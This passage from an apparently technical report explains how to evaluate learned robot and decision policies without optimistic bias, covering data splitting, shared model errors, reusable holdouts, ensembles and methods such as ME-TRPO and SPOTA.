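When there are only a few candidates, the engineers don't have to split the data. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, an earlier version of the 2019 paper, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) test every candidate on all the data but divide the permitted error rate, δ, by the number of candidates. This keeps the chance that any unsafe candidate passes to at most δ.

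With ten routes, each test would have an error rate of 0.5 per cent, and each route would need 51 clean trips instead of 29. The requirement grows slowly, to 160 clean trips for a million candidates. But the method needs a list of candidates drawn up in advance, which a neural network with continuously adjustable weights doesn't have.

They used this method to adjust the insulin doses of a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes, where too large a dose can cause dangerously low blood sugar. In 200 trials reported in the 2019 paper, the algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common, while a similar algorithm without the safety test often did. The test caused little delay in this example, because new policies began to pass it frequently after about 75 days of data, roughly when the other algorithm's policies became safe 95 per cent of the time.

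In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues changed the constraint to forbid any increase in time spent with high blood sugar. All 27 candidates either broke the new constraint or performed worse than the existing policy, and the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial.

### How to divide the data

Engineers should normally split the logs by whole episodes. A wet floor affects every record from the same shift, so if engineers split single records at random, both samples will contain the same wet floor and their errors will be correlated. If such conditions last for a week, splitting by week is safer. Thomas and colleagues kept whole episodes together. Mannor and colleagues sampled single mailing periods instead of whole customer histories, because their model assumes that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action. That assumption is harder to defend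 for a busy warehouse.

There is no agreed way to divide the data. More training data tends to give a better policy, and more held-out data gives a tighter bound. Holding back 80 per cent of the episodes instead of 20 halves the standard error of the held-out estimate. UMass' *Safety Test*, a tutorial on Seldonian algorithms, uses 40 per cent for choosing the candidate and 60 per cent for the test, calls this "an arbitrary choice" and says the best division is an open question. Mannor and colleagues suggest that trying different divisions can often settle it. But engineers who then report the division with the most favourable result bring back the selection that the split was meant to remove.

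With enough data, the loss in policy quality can be small. In the mail-order records, policies optimised on 20 per cent of the data were worth 0.9 per cent less than the optimum at a discount factor of 0.98. This slightly understates the loss, because the optimum came from data that included the validation sample. The loss would probably be larger for a warehouse with a year of logs and a handful of collisions, since most of the collisions might end up in one part of the data.

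Once the held-out estimate looks good, engineers may want to retrain on all the data to avoid wasting any. The retrained policy will often be better, but it is a different policy, and no held-out data remain to evaluate it. In the route example, retraining on all ten trips could switch the robots to a route that the safety test did not cover.

*Cross-fitting* uses every record for both training and evaluation. The engineers train one policy on the first half of the data and evaluate it on the second, then swap the halves to train and evaluate another policy, and average the two estimates. The average estimates how well the training procedure does with half the data, not the cost of either policy. If the operator tosses a coin to decide which policy to run, the average is an unbiased estimate of the expected cost. The two estimates are not independent, because the engineers use each half to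 train one policy and evaluate the other, so a standard confidence interval for the average may be too narrow.

When the data is split into more than two parts, the usual practice is to choose on all parts but one and evaluate on the one left out. Van Hasselt also tried the reverse, choosing on one part and evaluating on the rest, which gives a more biased but less variable estimate. In the simulation with click rates between 2 and 5 per cent, the reverse method with five or ten parts worked well for 30, 300 and 3,000 adverts. It did badly at choosing the degree of a polynomial, because one small part of the data was too little to fit the candidates well. Learned simulators also need a lot of data, so the usual method is probably better for them.

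## When does a separate evaluation model share the training model's errors?

Splitting the logs gives the training and evaluation models different random errors, but the two may still share systematic ones. Engineers usually pick the same type of model for both, fit both the same way, and take both halves of the data from the same robots under the same old policy. If any of these choices makes a manoeuvre look safer than it is in the training model, it will probably do the same in the evaluation model, and the search will already have favoured that manoeuvre.

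### Four reasons to trust the estimate

Bastani and colleagues collected the reasons that researchers give for trusting a model's estimate of an optimised policy. There are four main ones:

- The model is accurate on held-out data, *stable* (refitting it to other samples changes little) and *calibrated* (events to which it gives a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time).
- The old policy chose its actions at random, so no hidden cause links the action to the outcome.
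- The model is *well specified*, meaning that its family is rich enough to contain the true relationship.
- Engineers find the policy with one model and evaluate it with another, fitted to separate data.

If an evaluation model is well specified, or is accurate on randomly chosen actions, its estimate for any fixed policy should have little bias. Fitting it to separate data makes its random errors independent of the policy. Together, these two points seem to prove that the estimate should be about right on average.

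In the survey of *Management Science* described earlier, 25 of the 53 papers that computed their gains from a model appealed to accuracy, 19 to stability and seven to calibration. Only four fitted a separate evaluation model to held-out data. Another 11 held out data to test the model's predictions, then reported the training model's estimate of the gain. All 53 used the same model family to find the decision and to evaluate it.

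The weak step is the one from accuracy to low bias. Write R(x, a) for the evaluation model's predicted cost of action a in situation x, minus the true cost. For a policy π̂ that makes a single decision, the bias of the estimate is

the average of R(x, π̂(x)) over all situations x.

An accuracy test on the logs averages the squared error R² over the old policy's actions, not the new policy's. The result limits the bias only if the two policies are similar enough. If the new policy takes no action more than W times as often as the old policy did in the same situation, the bias is at most √W times the model's root-mean-square error on the logs. This limit is twice the error for W = 4 and ten times the error for W = 100. If the new policy takes an action that the old one never took, the error on the logs puts no limit on the bias.

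### A straight line and a sudden collapse

Bastani and colleagues construct two examples in which the bias remains after the data are split. The first, restated in terms of costs, can be illustrated with robot speeds. Suppose the old policy drove robots at random speeds t, distributed uniformly from 0 (standing still) to 1 (top speed). Let f(t) be the cost a robot saves at speed t compared with standing still. The saving rises linearly to a maximum of y_max at speed t₀. Beyond t₀ the robots begin to skid, and the saving falls linearly to zero at top speed.

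The engineers have unlimited logs without noise and fit a straight line through the origin, βt. Least squares gives

β = E[t·f(t)] / E[t²] = ((1 + t₀)y_max/6) / (1/3) = (1 + t₀)y_max/2.

The line rises over the whole range, so the search picks the top speed. The model predicts a saving of β there, but the true saving is zero, so the estimated cost is too low by (1 + t₀)y_max/2.

The model's average error on the logs is nevertheless small. The average of f² is y_max²/3, and the fitted line accounts for β²/3 of it. With ε = 1 − t₀ for the width of the collapse, the mean squared error is the difference:

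ε(4 − ε)y_max²/12.

| Width of the collapse, ε | Share of the variation explained | Root-mean-square error | Underestimate of the chosen policy's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 0.180 y_max | 0.95 y_max |
| 0.01 | 96% | 0.058 y_max | 0.995 y_max |
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 0.018 y_max | 0.9995 y_max |

As the collapse gets narrower, the model becomes more accurate and the bias grows. Splitting the data doesn't change the bias, because each half of an unlimited data set gives the same line. The reusing bias is therefore zero, and the whole gap is misspecification bias. Mannor and colleagues warned in 2007 about errors that come from a functional form shared by both models.

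A calibration check would hardly help. With ε = 0.01, the predicted saving over the fastest tenth of trips averages 0.945 y_max and the true saving averages 0.909 y_max, a difference most engineers would accept. They would see the problem only if they looked at the trips most like the ones the new policy makes. The 1% of logged trips faster than 0.99 saved half of y_max on average, but the line predicts nearly y_max for them.

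The logs therefore do contain evidence of the collapse, and a more flexible model fitted to them would capture it. Bastani and colleagues accept that such a sudden collapse may be rare in practice, but they needed one because their example has only one input. Because a real model has many inputs, many combinations of input values have few records in the logs. A simple formula can be badly wrong for those combinations without much effect on its average error.

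### One effect split between two features

In their other example the model family does contain the truth. Let x be how crowded the warehouse is, in standard deviations from the average. Crowding raises the cost of a trip by bx whichever aisle the robot takes. Nearly all logged trips went down the main aisle (t = 1), and a small share q, chosen at random, went down a side aisle (t = 0). The engineers fit

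cost = β₁t + β₂x + β₃tx.

The true values are β₂ = b and zero for the other two. But x and tx are equal on every main-aisle trip, so those trips determine only the sum β₂ + β₃. To get a stable answer, the engineers use *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal, so the penalty divides the effect evenly between β₂ and β₃. When side-aisle trips are rare enough, each of these two coefficients is b/(2 + λ), or about b/2 for a small penalty.

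The fitted model therefore predicts that crowding matters only half as much in the side aisle. The policy sends robots down the side aisle when the floor is crowded and down the main aisle when it is quiet. On quiet days the predicted cost is correct. On crowded days the model predicts bx/2 and the true cost is bx. Averaged over all days, the estimate is too low by

(b/2) × E[x when x > 0, otherwise 0] = b/(2√(2π)) ≈ 0.20b.

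The policy saves nothing, because the aisle makes no difference. The model looks excellent on the logs, where its excess mean squared error is only about qb²/4.

A model trained on fresh data has the same bias, since the even division comes from the penalty, not from chance. Bastani and colleagues prove that, for a suitable penalty, the bias measured by a freshly trained model is with high probability at least b/(3√(2π)) minus a term that vanishes as the data grow. All four reasons for trusting the estimate apply here, so even together they don't guarantee that it is accurate.

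However, the example depends on a penalty λ that is large relative to q, the share of side-aisle trips. For small λ and q, the false coefficient β₃ is about b/(2 + q/λ). The underestimate is then about 0.20b when q is far below λ, 0.13b when q equals λ, and 0.03b when q is ten times λ. In the proof, q shrinks as the logs grow and always stays far below λ. If q were fixed and λ shrank towards zero, the bias would disappear.

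The constants in the proof are also large, so at a failure probability of 5 per cent it can guarantee a bias above zero only with about 14 million records or more. With that many records, more than 50,000 trips would have used the side aisle, and regression without a penalty would show that the aisle makes no difference. The mechanism matters more than these numbers because real models with thousands of inputs can't do without a penalty so easily.

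The engineers could also have penalised β₃ alone. The penalty on the true coefficients would then be zero, and with enough data the fit would recover them. The error arose because they applied the same penalty to the general effect of crowding as to the difference between the aisles.

### Why more data makes the two models more alike

In both examples the two models make practically identical errors. More often they share only part of their error. Suppose ten policies have the same true cost. For each policy, the two models have a common error with standard deviation σ_s, which comes from the model family, the penalty or a gap in the logs. Each model also has its own random error with standard deviation σ_n. All the errors are normal with mean zero and independent between policies. The correlation between the two models' errors is then

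r = σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_n²).

The training model underestimates the chosen policy's cost by 1.54√(σ_s² + σ_n²) on average, and the evaluation model underestimates it by r times as much. Take a common error of 0.5 points and, with the original logs, a random error of 1 point:

| Amount of data | Correlation r | Training model's underestimate | Evaluation model's underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs | 0.2 | 1.72 | 0.34 |
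| 4 times as much | 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.54 |
| 16 times as much | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

With more data, the training model's estimate of the chosen policy's value becomes more accurate, but the separate evaluation model's estimate becomes less accurate. With little data, the search mostly picks a policy that the training model overrates by chance, and the evaluation model doesn't repeat that error. With more data, the chance errors are smaller, so the choice depends more on the errors both models share.

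The two models' estimates also get closer together while both remain too optimistic. Their closeness, like the stability that 19 of the surveyed papers cite, is evidence only about random errors. If both models estimate a loss of 3 points, an operator can conclude that more logs of the same kind wouldn't change the estimate much.

### A simulation in which no policy could help

Bastani and colleagues also ran a simulation based on the resettlement of refugees in the United States. In a method published in *Science* in 2018, researchers predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, then assign refugees to locations so that the predicted number in work is as high as possible. No location may exceed its capacity. (Employment is a reward, so an optimistic estimate here is one that is too high.)

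In the simulated version, a refugee's chance of finding work is the average of two numbers, one depending only on the person and the other only on the location, so swapping two refugees doesn't change the expected number who find work. When every location is full, all assignments are equally good, and any gain a model predicts is false.

In each of 250 runs, the researchers assigned 1,000 new refugees to 43 locations, using models trained on 33,000 earlier cases. They tried three types of model. *LASSO* regression uses a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. *Honest random forests* average many decision trees, using some records to choose each tree's splits and others to estimate its predictions. *Boosted trees* add up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it.

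| Model | Gain reported by the model that chose the assignment | Gain reported by models refitted to resampled training data |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | moderate | at least as large |
| Honest random forests | moderate | close to zero |
| Boosted trees | around 60% | smaller, but still large |

They attribute the LASSO result to misspecification, explaining that the model is so stable that each refit reproduces the same wrong pattern. They also warn against choosing a model based on this table. With other settings, LASSO and honest forests had larger biases than boosted trees, and resampled honest forests made sizeable errors in both directions. Importance weighting was right on average in the simulation but too noisy to judge a policy.

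The 60 per cent figure is an own-model estimate. The refitted models don't provide a clean split either, because each used cases drawn with replacement from the same 33,000. The simulation never evaluates an assignment with a model trained on entirely separate refugees, so it doesn't show how much of the false gain would remain with a proper split. The evidence on that comes from the two constructed examples.

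### The same method on real refugees

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied with real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. The resettlement agency had placed refugees without regard to their expected success, and some happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, so their recorded outcomes provide a check that does not rest on the model alone. The table shows estimated gains in percentage points, first for the original 2018 assignments and then for new assignments of the 2016 arrivals. The employment rate under the agency's placements was about 34 per cent in both cases.

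| Assignments | Model alone | Recorded outcomes alone | Model corrected by recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, boosted trees | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| New, Bayesian trees | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

(The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.) Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. The matching probably helps, since the model's estimates look reasonable beside the others and the interval excludes zero in several further versions of the analysis. But the intervals are much too wide to measure the model's bias. The corrected estimate for the original assignments is compatible with no gain, which would make the model's entire 13.2 points an error, and with a gain almost twice the model's estimate.

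The boosted trees fitted to real data estimated a gain of 39 per cent of the employment rate. Those fitted to simulated data estimated around 60 per cent although no gain was possible, so they probably fitted more noise. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models gave conservative estimates because regularisation shrank the predicted differences between locations. A model that understates those differences also understates the gain from good matching.

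Regularisation can make optimisation look less valuable by shrinking the differences between options. It can also produce a false gain, as in the ridge example, when shrinking a general effect creates differences that don't exist. Even the first kind of shrinkage can be dangerous in a safety estimate. If a simulator predicts similar outcomes for a half-metre pass and a two-metre pass, it understates how much more dangerous the closer pass is.

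### Policies that nobody optimised in the model

Learned models have worked well for evaluating policies that weren't trained in them. In *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021) fitted models to logged data from nine simulated control tasks and used them to estimate the returns of a varied set of policies. A standard model predicts each part of the next situation, such as the angle of a robot's joint, separately. Their *autoregressive* model predicts the parts one after another, using those already predicted. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and true rankings of the policies on five of the tasks, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

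| Task | Standard model | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming fish | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Running humanoid | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Running cheetah | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Turning an object with a finger | 0.08 | 0.57 |

The autoregressive model had the best median score of all the methods tested, including several that use no simulator. On one task, inserting a ball with a robot arm, its ranking was worse than chance. Both models learned from the same data, but their scores differed greatly on the humanoid and finger tasks, so changing the model family can change the errors a lot.

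The test policies came from four algorithms, one for imitation learning and three for reinforcement learning. None of these algorithms searched for a policy inside the models that Zhang and colleagues evaluated, so training could not exploit those models' errors. According to *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023), the benchmark's creators trained the policies on the logged data, which can keep them close to the situations in the logs. The logs therefore probably covered most of the situations the policies reached.

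Another part of the benchmark is harder. Its policies learned by trial and error in the task itself, so they are less likely to resemble the logged behaviour (*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) evaluates a learned model on 15 data sets from this part, and *STITCH-OPE* (2025) uses it to test ten policies of varying ability on each of three tasks, over runs of 768 steps. These are better tests of coverage, but again nobody had optimised the policies against the model used to evaluate them.

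The even newer robot-video simulator of Davies and colleagues, described earlier, gave similarly encouraging results, with small errors both for fixed policies and for one trained briefly inside it. So learned models can evaluate policies accurately when those policies were chosen without regard to the models' errors. A held-out evaluation model meets this condition only to the extent that its errors differ from the training model's.

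### Should engineers stop using models for evaluation?

Bastani and colleagues advise against using a model to fill in missing outcomes when evaluating a policy, however good the model looks. They worry most about medium-sized data sets, which are large enough to produce an accurate-looking model but too small for a precise check against recorded outcomes. The model-based estimate then looks precise despite its bias, because the unbiased estimate from recorded outcomes is too noisy to reveal the error. The refugee data fit this description well.

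The advice is sound for anyone who wants to announce a gain or certify that a policy is safe, but it goes too far as a general rule because the alternative isn't always available. Importance weighting needs an old policy that sometimes took the new policy's actions, and many warehouse robots follow fixed rules. Their operator can choose only between a model and trials on the real floor, and would reasonably want an estimate from a model before starting the trials. A separate model is usually a better source for that estimate than the training model, provided the operator remembers that the estimate has an unknown bias.

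### Choosing a less similar model

Using different data helps most when the datasets are more than random splits of the same logs. Two random halves of one year's logs cover the same season, floor plan and old policy, so they tend to have the same gaps. Logs from another warehouse, or from a period when the robots followed other rules, have different gaps. They may also describe a floor that works differently, which would replace the shared error with a new one. That can still be worthwhile, because the policy search has not exploited the new error.

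The evaluation model can also use different inputs. For example, a model given the staff timetable could distinguish a quiet aisle from one that people use at lunchtime, which a training model given only the robots' positions can't do. In the example of the sudden collapse, a different model family would be enough. A model that averages the logged savings within narrow bands of speed would reveal the loss near top speed.

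Physical knowledge is useful because it doesn't come from the logs. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs v²/(2a) = 1 metre to stop. A simulator in which it stops within half a metre must be wrong, even if the simulator matches every logged stop. But we can't use physics to predict how often a person steps out from behind a shelf.

Average accuracy is a poor way to choose among candidate models unless they are already good. Zhang and colleagues trained 48 versions of each type of model and compared their accuracy on held-out records with their ability to evaluate policies. Versions with very good held-out scores generally evaluated policies well, but among weaker versions the score was a much less reliable guide to that ability. It makes sense to give extra weight to the held-out records that most resemble what the new policy does, such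 as the fastest trips in the speed example.

Engineers should choose the evaluation model before they see its prediction for the new policy, because reporting the most favourable prediction from several models would bring back the optimizer's curse.

They can also test the whole procedure as Bastani and colleagues did, on artificial logs in which no policy can do better than the old one. If the evaluation model still predicts a saving, the procedure is producing it. Finding no saving is weaker evidence that the procedure is sound, since the real warehouse may contain errors that the artificial one lacks.

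### Situations that the logs don't contain

Suppose two warehouses have identical logs, in which robots always kept two metres apart. The new policy, which lets robots pass half a metre apart, would lose 1 point a shift in the first warehouse, where such passes are harmless, and 9 in the second, where they often end in collisions. Any method that uses only the logs must give the same estimate for both warehouses, so it is wrong by at least 4 points in at least one. This holds for every model family and every way of splitting the data.

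If a different model gives a different estimate for half-metre passes, the operator learns that the estimate depends on an assumption, which is a good reason to stop. If the two models agree, they may simply be extrapolating from the same two-metre records in the same way. Data from another warehouse help only if robots there have passed at half a metre. A physical calculation helps only with the part of the danger it describes, and only if someone has measured its inputs, such as braking force.

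## Can held-out models be used during training without losing their independence?

An evaluation model gives a fair estimate only if the engineers settle on a policy without consulting it. They will be tempted to use it earlier, to decide when to stop training. The cost in the training model tends to keep falling as long as training continues, so it gives no stopping point. The cost in the evaluation model may fall and then rise again, and its lowest point looks like the natural place to stop. The engineers could also use the evaluation model to pick the best of several *checkpoints* (versions of the policy saved during training) or to help choose settings such as the discount factor.

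All of these uses select a policy partly for the evaluation model's errors, even though the training itself includes no held-out records. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists tuning settings and checking a stopping condition among the common ways analysts reuse held-out data.

### Ten checks on the same held-out trips

In the earlier example, ten equally dangerous routes each have a crash probability of 0.2, five training trips and five held-out trips. If the engineers choose a route on the training trips and check only that one, the held-out estimate is 0.2 on average. If they instead check all ten routes on the held-out trips and keep the one with the fewest crashes, the reported crash probability averages 0.004, the same as if nobody had split the data. Even checking a shortlist of two this way roughly halves the estimate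 from 0.2.

Repeating a pass-or-fail test has a similar effect. If the engineers put ten routes, each with a crash probability of 0.1, through the 29-trip test, the chance that at least one passes is 38 per cent.

Picking a checkpoint from a single training run usually creates less bias than tuning settings, because the checkpoints are near-copies and the evaluation model's errors on them are similar. Different settings tend to produce less similar policies. For ten equally good policies whose errors are normal with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the lowest estimate is too low by 1.54σ√(1 − ρ) on average, or 0.49σ when the correlation is 0.9 and 1.54σ when the errors are independent.

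Selection of this kind is already common in robotics. *World Model for Robot Learning* describes systems that rank policies, and checkpoints of one policy, entirely inside a learned simulator. *BWM* (2026) uses one simulator both to generate training data and to rank policies before anyone tries them on a robot. A simulator used for ranking only has to get the order right, as the video simulator in *PrimeSim* did for all eight test policies. *RACE* (2026) ranks checkpoints on held-out demonstrations without running a simulator. In either case, the score used to pick the winner is no longer a fair estimate of the winner's performance.

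### A third part of the data

The standard remedy is to divide the logs into three parts. Engineers fit the training model to the first part. They fit a second model to the second part and use it as often as they like to decide when to stop training, pick checkpoints and tune settings. Once the policy is final, they fit a third model to the third part, compute the policy's cost in it once, and report that figure.

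The second part still helps the engineers choose a route. In the version of the example with one safer route, they find that route more often if they use the trips from both of the first two parts to choose. Five more trips per route from a third part then give an estimate for the chosen route that is right on average.

Splitting the logs three ways makes the final estimate noisier. If the logs contain twelve collisions, a random split puts four in the third part on average, but about one time in twenty that part gets one or none.

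The same rule applies to anything else that guides training. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a learned judge of success used as a training reward should not also be used to evaluate the final policy, because training may exploit the judge's errors. It recommends evaluating the policy with independent judges, other sensors or a sample of human ratings.

A third part of the data can be used for only one fair estimate. If the reported cost is over the budget and the engineers adjust the policy in response, they have used the third part for selection too. They then need either fresh data or a way to limit what they learn from each check.

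### What a reusable holdout offers

One way to preserve independence is to tell the engineers very little. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the earlier answers fit into k bits, seeing them can raise the chance of a false conclusion by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. Suppose the operator lets the engineers submit up to ten policies, says only whether each has passed, and accepts the first that does. Before the third submission, the only possible history is two failures, so the third policy can't depend on anything else in the held-out data. There are therefore only ten possible tests to guard against, and dividing the permitted error rate by ten is enough, as with a fixed list of ten candidates. Nobody has to draw up the list in advance, so the method also suits neural networks. If the engineers may go on submitting after a pass, there are 1,023 possible tests, and the number of clean trips required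 rises from 51 to 95. Telling them the estimated cost each time would reveal far more than one bit.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The reusable holdout*, a companion paper in *Science*, showed that ordinary reuse of held-out data can make a classifier look much more accurate than it is. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from 500 of them. Its accuracy on the held-out records was over 63 per cent. They point out that cross-validation would not have prevented this.

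Their algorithm, *Thresholdout*, stands between the analyst and the held-out data. For any statistic the analyst asks about, it works as follows:

1. It compares the statistic's average on the training data with its average on the held-out data.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, give or take some random noise, it returns the training average.
3. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of corrections.
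4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise keeps the answers from depending much on any single held-out record, so the analyst can't tailor the next question to the quirks of those records. The idea comes from *differential privacy*, a method of protecting individuals in a database. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out records, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of the number of records. In the blog post *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) suggests using such methods for the internal benchmarks on which companies repeatedly test a system.

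The proven guarantee needs a great deal of data. For m questions, B corrections, a tolerance of τ and a failure probability of β, the theorem holds with

1,536 × B × ln(4m/β)/τ²

held-out records. With 100 questions, ten corrections, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, that is about 13.8 million. Cutting the held-out data into 100 fresh samples and using each once would take only about 41,500, by Hoeffding's inequality. On these figures the reusable holdout needs less data only beyond roughly 32,000 questions. The constants are pessimistic, since the algorithm worked in the experiment with 10,000 held-out records, and *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) improves the underlying theorem.

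Thresholdout is also poorly suited to trained policies. It saves corrections when most training estimates are about right, but a policy's estimated cost in its own model is usually too low, so many of the checks would use up a correction. The theory also assumes independent records and a statistic that is an average of values between 0 and 1, or at least one that a single record can't change much. Records from the same shift are not independent, so each shift would have to count as one record, which limits how many records a year can supply. The cost computed in a fitted evaluation model isn't a simple average either, and one recorded collision may change it a lot. Even a perfect reusable holdout protects only against reuse, not against errors that all the logs share.

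### ME-TRPO: stopping when too few models predict improvement

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, used an *ensemble*, a set of models trained for the same task, to decide when to stop. Their method, ME-TRPO, trains a policy in several neural networks at once. At every simulated step, it picks one of the networks at random to predict the next situation. After every five updates, it computes the policy's performance in each network separately. Training continues while more than 70 per cent of them predict an improvement, which with five networks means at least four. If the policy keeps failing this check for 25 updates, training stops. The policy then collects new data in the real task, and the cycle starts again. (The "real" tasks were six robots in a physics simulator.)

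The rule addresses a problem they demonstrated with a single network. On a swimming robot, the policy's predicted performance rose towards the end of each round of training while its real performance fell. They write that using the same network to decide when to stop early didn't help enough, because it tends to make consistent mistakes. Larger ensembles of up to 20 networks improved the final policies.

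But the networks used to decide when to stop are also the ones the policy trains in. They all learn from the same data and differ only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples. An update that exploits an error shared by four of the five networks passes the check. The 70 per cent rule can therefore limit how much the policy exploits errors peculiar to one network, but the ensemble's final performance estimate is still an own-model estimate.

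Kurutach and colleagues compared six ways of deciding when to stop:

- the policy's true performance
- its average return in the training simulations
- a fixed limit of 50 updates
- a fixed limit of five updates
- the prediction of one network
- the predictions of the whole ensemble

The ensemble did well across the tasks, and so did a fixed limit when it was well tuned. Surprisingly, using true performance to decide when to stop training did not give the best results. This rule was too cautious, so the policies explored too little and the next round's networks had poorer data to learn from. A warehouse with a fixed set of logs has no next round, so this drawback wouldn't apply there. The comparison also measured how good the policies became, not how accurately their performance could be predicted.

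### SPOTA: fresh simulators in every round

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, kept training and judging further apart. Their simulators are physics engines, not learned models. Each one draws its masses, friction coefficients, delays and other parameters at random from ranges that the engineers specify, so new simulators cost only computing time. Their method, SPOTA, repeats these steps:

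1. Draw a set of simulators and train a *candidate policy* in them.
2. Draw several fresh sets and train a *reference policy* in each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in that reference policy's own simulators, with the same starting positions and noise, and record how much better the reference policy does.
4. Resample these differences many times (the bootstrap) to get an upper confidence bound on their average.
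5. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise start again with more simulators.

The bound is meant to cover the *optimality gap*, which is how much worse the candidate is than the best possible policy, averaged over all the simulators that the ranges allow. Each reference policy has an advantage in step 3 because it trained in the simulators used for the comparison. The optimizer's curse makes the test stricter, since the candidate seems further behind the best policy than it is. This works only if training finds nearly the best policy for each fresh set, which reinforcement learning can't guarantee. Some reference policies did worse than the candidate, and in those cases SPOTA substitutes the result of a better reference policy, or zero if there is none.

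A candidate with a small optimality gap can still exceed the cost budget, because even the best policy may exceed it. The procedure also needs many simulators. With ten reference policies, each trained in as many simulators as the candidate, only one simulator in eleven contributes to the policy the robot will use.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult who has landed at random on either Mars or Venus. The person can change only how far the spring extends, and wants to minimize the shot's average height. They define the bias as how far the lowest average height in the sample falls below the lowest true average that any extension could achieve. With 30 random draws of the planet, it is about 0.91 metres. The true height for the chosen extension exceeds the estimate by at least this much on average.

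They also tested policies on two real devices, with no further training. One device tilts a plate to keep a ball in the middle, and the other moves a cart to balance a pole. They ran each policy 40 times on the first device and ten times on the second. Policies trained on a single standard model had solved both tasks in simulation but failed in all but two of the runs with the ball and in every run with the pole. Policies trained with random simulator parameters succeeded in most cases, including policies from a rival method that has no such stopping rule. The trials are therefore good evidence for varying the simulators but little evidence about whether the bound is accurate.

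SPOTA's guarantee assumes that the real device lies within the range of the simulators. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021), training with fixed ranges usually gives a worse final policy than adjusting the ranges to real data. SPOTA is also harder for a warehouse operator with a learned simulator to use, because it draws fresh simulators for every round and the operator can't get a fresh year of logs each time.

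### Ensembles of simulators as judges

The usual substitute for fresh logs is to resample the old ones. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, studied this as a way to choose an algorithm that will keep learning after deployment. They fit a simulator to each of several resamples of the logs and choose the algorithm with the best average performance across the simulators, whereas the common practice is to fit one simulator to the logs and choose the algorithm that does best in it. The ensemble only scores the algorithms and does not change how they learn.

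Averaging over an ensemble of simulators penalises policies that do well only if the fitted simulator is exactly right. Suppose policy A loses 3 points at the estimated floor friction but 5 points if the friction is a little higher or lower, while policy B loses 3.5 points in all three cases. A looks better in a single simulator that uses the estimated friction. In an ensemble spread evenly over the three values, A loses 4.3 points on average, so B looks better.

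In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues estimated the mass, friction and damping of two simulated walking robots from recorded episodes, then chose among 25 or 30 combinations of reward settings. Both rules had 12 training runs per combination. The table shows the average success score of the chosen settings on the true robot over 300 repetitions.

| Recorded episodes | Hopper, one simulator | Hopper, ensemble of 12 | Walker, one simulator | Walker, ensemble of 12 |
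|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.933 | 0.956 | 0.585 | 0.594 |
| 80 | 0.965 | 0.971 | 0.594 | 0.616 |
| 320 | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.590 | 0.610 |

The ensemble made the better choice in all six cases, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The gains were modest. On the second robot, the best settings would have scored 0.689, and the ensemble closed at most about a fifth of the gap to that score.

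Even when the choices are better, the winner's score isn't a fair estimate, because it is still the best of 25 or 30 scores. The resampled simulators also scatter around the fitted simulator, not around the truth, so averaging them doesn't cancel the fitted simulator's error. Guo and colleagues assume that the logs and the deployment come from the same environment, but a warehouse floor may change.

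*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) also keeps a learned model solely for choosing settings, but not every method separates evaluation from training in this way. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) train a policy in an ensemble of learned models, use the median of its simulated returns to tune some of the settings, and report the same median as the expected performance. On standard benchmarks, the average error was less than a quarter of that of fitted Q evaluation, a method that estimates a policy's long-run value from the logs without simulating it. This is encouraging for an estimate with so little independence, but it doesn't show that the method would do as well where every model in the ensemble is wrong in the same way.

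Kadir (2026), in *RankCert*, used five families of simulated student, deliberately built on different assumptions about learning, to choose among eight fixed tutoring policies. All five families had passed a test of predictive accuracy. In each trial, Kadir evaluated the policies with four families and treated the fifth as the truth, and the families took turns in that role. In the subject area with the least agreement, two families ranked the same policy first only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random picks. Predictive accuracy on past answers was therefore a poor guide to whether two families would rank the same policy first.

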